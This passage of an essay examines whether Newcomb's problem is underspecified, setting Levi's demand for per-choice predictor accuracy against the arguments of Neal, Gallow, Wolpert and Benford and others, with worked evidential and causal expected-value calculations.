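The simplest reply to Levi is to add the missing accuracy figures to the story. Gallow does so in a parenthesis in *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of an essay collection. In his version, an evil genius has already given you an envelope containing a cheque, and you can now hand her £1,000 or keep your money. The cheque is for £1,000,000 if she predicted that you would pay and for £1,000 if she predicted that you wouldn't. She has been right about 60% of the time with thousands of other people, and "her reliability is independent of whether they paid or not".

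That last clause makes a and b both 0.6, which is all an evidential decision theorist needs. The expected value is £599,400 for paying and £400,600 for not paying.

Neal requires equal accuracy because he thinks the problem should specify the predictor's skill regardless of how many people choose each option. He makes the two figures equal mainly for simplicity, and notes that James Joyce (2018) lets them differ somewhat. But Neal doubts that people's intuitions carry over to very unequal figures. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.9, the expected value is $200,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. A one-boxer would have to give up $1,000 while thinking it 80% likely that the closed box is empty. Neal supposes that some evidential decision theorists would one-box here, since it doubles their chance of getting the million.

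Levi's objection that a description omits the predictor's accuracy for each choice doesn't apply when the description gives both figures, but people still disagree about what to do. In a 1992 experiment that Neal describes, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky offered 40 people a choice between box B alone and both boxes. Box A held 20 points, and box B held either 250 points or nothing. They told participants that a computer program had predicted their choice, and that 92% of earlier participants who took only box B had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who took both. On those figures, box B alone is worth an average of 230 points and both boxes are worth 62.5, but 35% of the participants still took both.

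The program didn't exist and the stakes were about a dollar, so the result is weak evidence of how people would choose with a million dollars. But the participants had an accuracy figure for each choice, and about a third of them chose the act with the much lower evidential expected value.

Nozick expected even more people to two-box when the predictor is less reliable. He presumed that if it were right with probability 0.6, everyone would take both boxes. Neal thinks many people would still take only one. With Nozick's payoffs, the expected values at 0.6 are $600,000 for one-boxing and $401,000 for two-boxing.

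### How a realistic predictor could be equally accurate about both choices

Neal describes a realistic predictor. It sorts people into groups by ordinary facts, such as birthplace, height and whether they have taken a philosophy course, and it knows roughly what share of each group takes one box.

In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. Out of 1,000 people, that makes 150 one-boxers and 850 two-boxers. The obvious method is to forecast the more common choice in each group. The predictor then correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers and 760 of the 850 two-boxers. To be equally accurate about both, it must also forecast one-boxing for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the larger group.

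| Method | One-boxers foreseen | Two-boxers foreseen | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecast two-boxing | 0% | 100% | 85% |
| Forecast the more common choice in each group | 73.3% | 89.4% | 87% |
| Add random one-box forecasts in the larger group | 77.0% | 77.0% | 77% |

The predictor with equal accuracies is right less often overall than one that always forecasts two-boxing. Yet an evidential decision theorist facing the first predictor should one-box, since the expected value is $770,000 for one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing. This supports Levi's claim that overall accuracy is the wrong figure to use. It also means that equal accuracy is a substantial assumption, since a predictor that makes its best guess about each person would be equally accurate about both choices only by coincidence.

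Collecting the data is difficult because people may not do with real money what they say they would do in a hypothetical case. Neal's predictor therefore has to lie to a sample of people by claiming some accuracy R, perhaps bribing others to vouch for it, and then watch what they choose. If the results show that it couldn't achieve R, it has to repeat the test with a new sample and a lower figure, since people may choose differently when they hear a different figure. Neal admits that the search might never find a workable accuracy above 50.05%, though he thinks it probably would.

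### Do the figures apply to this chooser?

A chooser may have reason to think that the general figures are wrong for him, like the lifelong two-boxer who switches at the last minute. Neal rules this out with a second condition, that nothing the chooser knows should change his probability that the forecast is correct, given either choice.

A game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) violates this condition. An oracle called Cassandra is right 99% of the time. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and Cassandra asked her only whether she was one. Neal points out that the contestant knows philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out that the closed box is empty before she chooses. She then learns nothing more about the box from her own choice, so evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes despite Cassandra's 99% accuracy.

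The effect can also be partial. Neal considers a predictor that is correct for 70% of one-boxers and 70% of two-boxers, and a population split 80–20 between two groups. Suppose a chooser knows which group he belongs to but has no idea how common one-boxing is in either. After choosing, he should be 71.7% confident that the prediction was correct if he is in the larger group, and 63.1% confident if he is in the smaller one.

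The differences can be much larger if he has some idea of what each group does. In another of Neal's cases, the chooser is in the smaller group and expects one-boxing to be more common there than in the larger group. He should be 76.9% confident that the forecast was correct if he one-boxes, but only 28.7% confident if he two-boxes, since he already suspects that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for people like him. For this chooser, the expected value is $769,000 for one-boxing and $714,000 for two-boxing. Using the official 70% figures, the values would be $700,000 and $301,000.

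Levi would question how Neal gets these numbers. In Neal's calculation, the chooser treats his own choice as evidence about his group, so if he one-boxes, he raises his estimate of how many others do the same. To do this, he needs a probability that he will one-box given each possible share of one-boxers in the group. Averaging over those shares gives him a probability for his own choice, and Levi thinks a person should not have such a probability while deliberating.

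One way to keep the figures at 70% is to ensure that the chooser has no idea which group he is in. Joyce ties the act to the prediction more tightly. According to Gallow, Joyce requires the chooser to be certain that he will perform an act if and only if his brain was in a particular state earlier, and to believe that the prediction is correlated with that state. Someone who thinks his choice might be unpredictable is therefore not facing Newcomb's problem in Joyce's sense.

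Some philosophers think that in any realistic case, self-knowledge would stop a choice from being evidence about the forecast. Ellery Eells argued in 1981 that if rational choosers know their own beliefs and desires, their acts give them no further evidence about the forecast. Evidential decision theory would then recommend two-boxing as well. Neal replies that this holds only if everyone who faces the boxes is perfectly rational, in which case they would all make the same choice and predicting it would take no skill.

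### Why causal decision theorists don't need the figures

For a causal decision theorist, the accuracy figures were never needed, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the probability of the million.

Gallow makes a similar point about whether a choice can be predicted at all. Reuben Stern, a contributor to the collection, suggests that the two theories really disagree about the nature of choice. Gallow objects that predictability affects only the evidential decision theorist's answer, since a causal decision theorist would refuse to pay the evil genius either way.

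Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, cite Levi's 1975 paper as an example of two-boxing without dominance reasoning. They don't rely on dominance either, even in its causal form, because they think it gives the wrong answer in cases like the one with the $40 envelope. They argue instead from what each act would actually yield. The chooser doesn't know how much either act would yield, but he knows that taking both boxes would yield $1,000 more.

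### An argument from a single forecast for everybody

None of this will persuade an evidential decision theorist, who thinks the chooser should care what his act indicates. Neal tries to change her mind with an "impersonal" version of the problem. The predictor makes a single forecast for everybody, based on what most people do, so either every closed box holds a million or none does.

Suppose the chooser knows that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and thinks the two equally likely. If he regards himself as typical, then on learning his own choice he should be 80% confident that most people choose the same way. One-boxing therefore has an evidential expected value of $800,000, and two-boxing $201,000. The values would be the same with a predictor that is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers, but this predictor is always right about people who make one choice and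 always wrong about people who make the other.

The a and b in the evidential calculation are therefore the chooser's own conditional probabilities. They can differ from the predictor's actual success rates if the chooser doesn't know those rates. To fill the gap Levi identified, an author has to specify what the chooser believes about the predictor as well as how accurate the predictor is.

In the impersonal version, two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, because everybody's closed box has the same contents. Neal thinks this makes it clearer that two-boxing is right. He then argues that the ordinary problem is no different when the predictor relies on groups. The chooser's upbringing, education or genes may have influenced his choice and those of the people the predictor studied. Neal thinks that if the chooser knew exactly how, he would clearly do best to take both boxes,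 so he should also take both when he doesn't know.

John Pollock argued along similar lines, using a case in which the predictor relies on a gene that has a one-box variant and a two-box variant. Pollock thinks that a chooser who has taken a genetic test should take both boxes whatever the result, and so has no reason to pay $500 for the test instead of taking both boxes straight away. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, replies that the chooser faces a different problem before the test, because only then is his act evidence of what is in the box. In Ahmed's view, anyone who assumes that this difference doesn't matter is assuming that evidential decision theory is wrong.

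The smoking lesion case is harder for Ahmed's side. A lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Nearly everyone agrees that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke in this case. Evidential decision theorists usually explain this by saying that the smoker's craving is already evidence of the lesion, so smoking gives her no further evidence of it. Neal changes the story so that everybody wants to smoke and the lesion affects how people make decisions, which means that a craving is no longer evidence of the lesion. He still thinks that she should smoke, but admits that this is an intuition a defender of evidential decision theory might not share.

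### Why near-perfect prediction might be different

Neal makes an exception for predictors that are almost never wrong. He thinks an accuracy of, say, 99.99% would require simulating a person's thoughts in detail. He also assumes that an accurate enough simulation of a person would be conscious. The chooser then can't tell whether he is the real person or the simulation.

If he is the real person, one-boxing costs him $1,000. If he is the simulation, his decision to one-box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the real person's box. With an equal chance of being either, the causal expected value of one-boxing is higher by

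½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

Causal decision theory therefore recommends one-boxing. The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in this calculation either. The answer changes because the chooser's decision may now affect what is in the box.

The argument depends on the simulation caring about what the real person gets. Neal thinks it would be bizarre if the simulation didn't care, since it has nearly the same thoughts as the real person and doesn't know it is a simulation. A chooser who cared only about his own winnings could ignore the possibility that he is simulated, and under causal decision theory he should still take both boxes. Neal also concedes that this may not count as Newcomb's problem, because the chooser can't be sure the predictor has already filled the boxes.

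### Levi's two urns

Levi's 1982 urn case, which Johnson quotes, has the same conditional probabilities as a case with a predictor that is right 90% of the time about each choice. But in the urn case, if the chooser one-boxes, his closed box comes from the urn where 90 of the 100 boxes hold a million, and if he two-boxes, it comes from the urn where only 10 do.

The chooser's act affects what he finds in the closed box, just as studying affects whether a student passes an exam. So dominance does not favour two-boxing, even though the open box adds $1,000 whether or not the closed box he receives holds a million.

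A causal decision theorist would instead consider what is in both of the boxes the demon drew, since the choice can't affect that.

| Which drawn boxes hold a million | Probability | Better act | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.09 | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
| Only the one from the 10-in-100 urn | 0.01 | Two-boxing | $1,001,000 |
| Only the one from the 90-in-100 urn | 0.81 | One-boxing | $999,000 |
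| Neither | 0.09 | Two-boxing | $1,000 |

Neither act is better in every row, so dominance doesn't apply. Weighting the advantages by their probabilities puts one-boxing ahead by $799,000, the same margin as in the evidential calculation. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, there is only one closed box, and the chooser gets it either way. A causal decision theorist can therefore one-box with the urns and two-box with the predictor, although the conditional probabilities are the same. An evidential decision theorist one-boxes in both cases.

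### Are there two different games?

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, also argue that the problem is underspecified, but for a different reason from Levi's. They start from the two standard ways of writing the joint probability of a choice and a forecast:

P(choice & forecast) = P(forecast | choice) × P(choice)

P(choice & forecast) = P(choice | forecast) × P(forecast)

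They use each formula to describe a game. A one-boxer, whom they call Fearful, uses the first formula. In his game, the predictor controls the probability of each forecast given each choice, and Fearful controls only the probability of his own choice. If the predictor is perfect, Fearful's best strategy is to take one box. A two-boxer, whom they call Realist, uses the second formula. In his game, the predictor controls the probability of each forecast, and Realist can pick any probability of one-boxing, as long as it is the same whatever the forecast was. Realist's best strategy is to take both boxes.

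Wolpert and Benford prove that the chooser can't be playing both games. Suppose the predictor is right with probability 0.9 about each choice, and the chooser one-boxes with probability ½. He one-boxes 90% of the time when the predictor forecast one-boxing, and 10% of the time when it forecast two-boxing. His probability of one-boxing depends on the forecast, which Realist's game doesn't allow. This holds at any accuracy above 50%, unless the chooser is certain to make one particular choice. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question has no answer until someone specifies which game it is, and that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant.

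The two formulas don't contradict each other, since any joint probability can be written either way. The conflict comes from Realist's extra assumption that the choice is statistically independent of the forecast. Under that assumption, the predictor can't be better than chance at distinguishing one-boxers from two-boxers. The two games therefore conflict at any accuracy above 50%, but the best choice within Fearful's game still depends on the accuracy, with the usual cut-off of 50.05%.

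Levi objects that numbers are missing, and an author can answer him by stating a and b. That wouldn't satisfy Wolpert and Benford, whose proof already assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about both choices. And choosing Fearful's game wouldn't satisfy Levi if the description still gave only overall accuracy.

Neal replies that Realist's game leaves out the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, which is that the predictor has some skill. Two-boxers can accept that the predictor is skilled and that the choice is good evidence of the forecast, because their causal argument requires only that the choice has no effect on the forecast. Wolpert and Benford avoid the notion of causation because they consider it controversial, and they say their analysis would be the same if the predictor made its "prediction" after seeing the choice. A causal decision theorist would disagree, because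 if the predictor waited to see the choice before filling the closed box, one-boxing would cause the million to be there.
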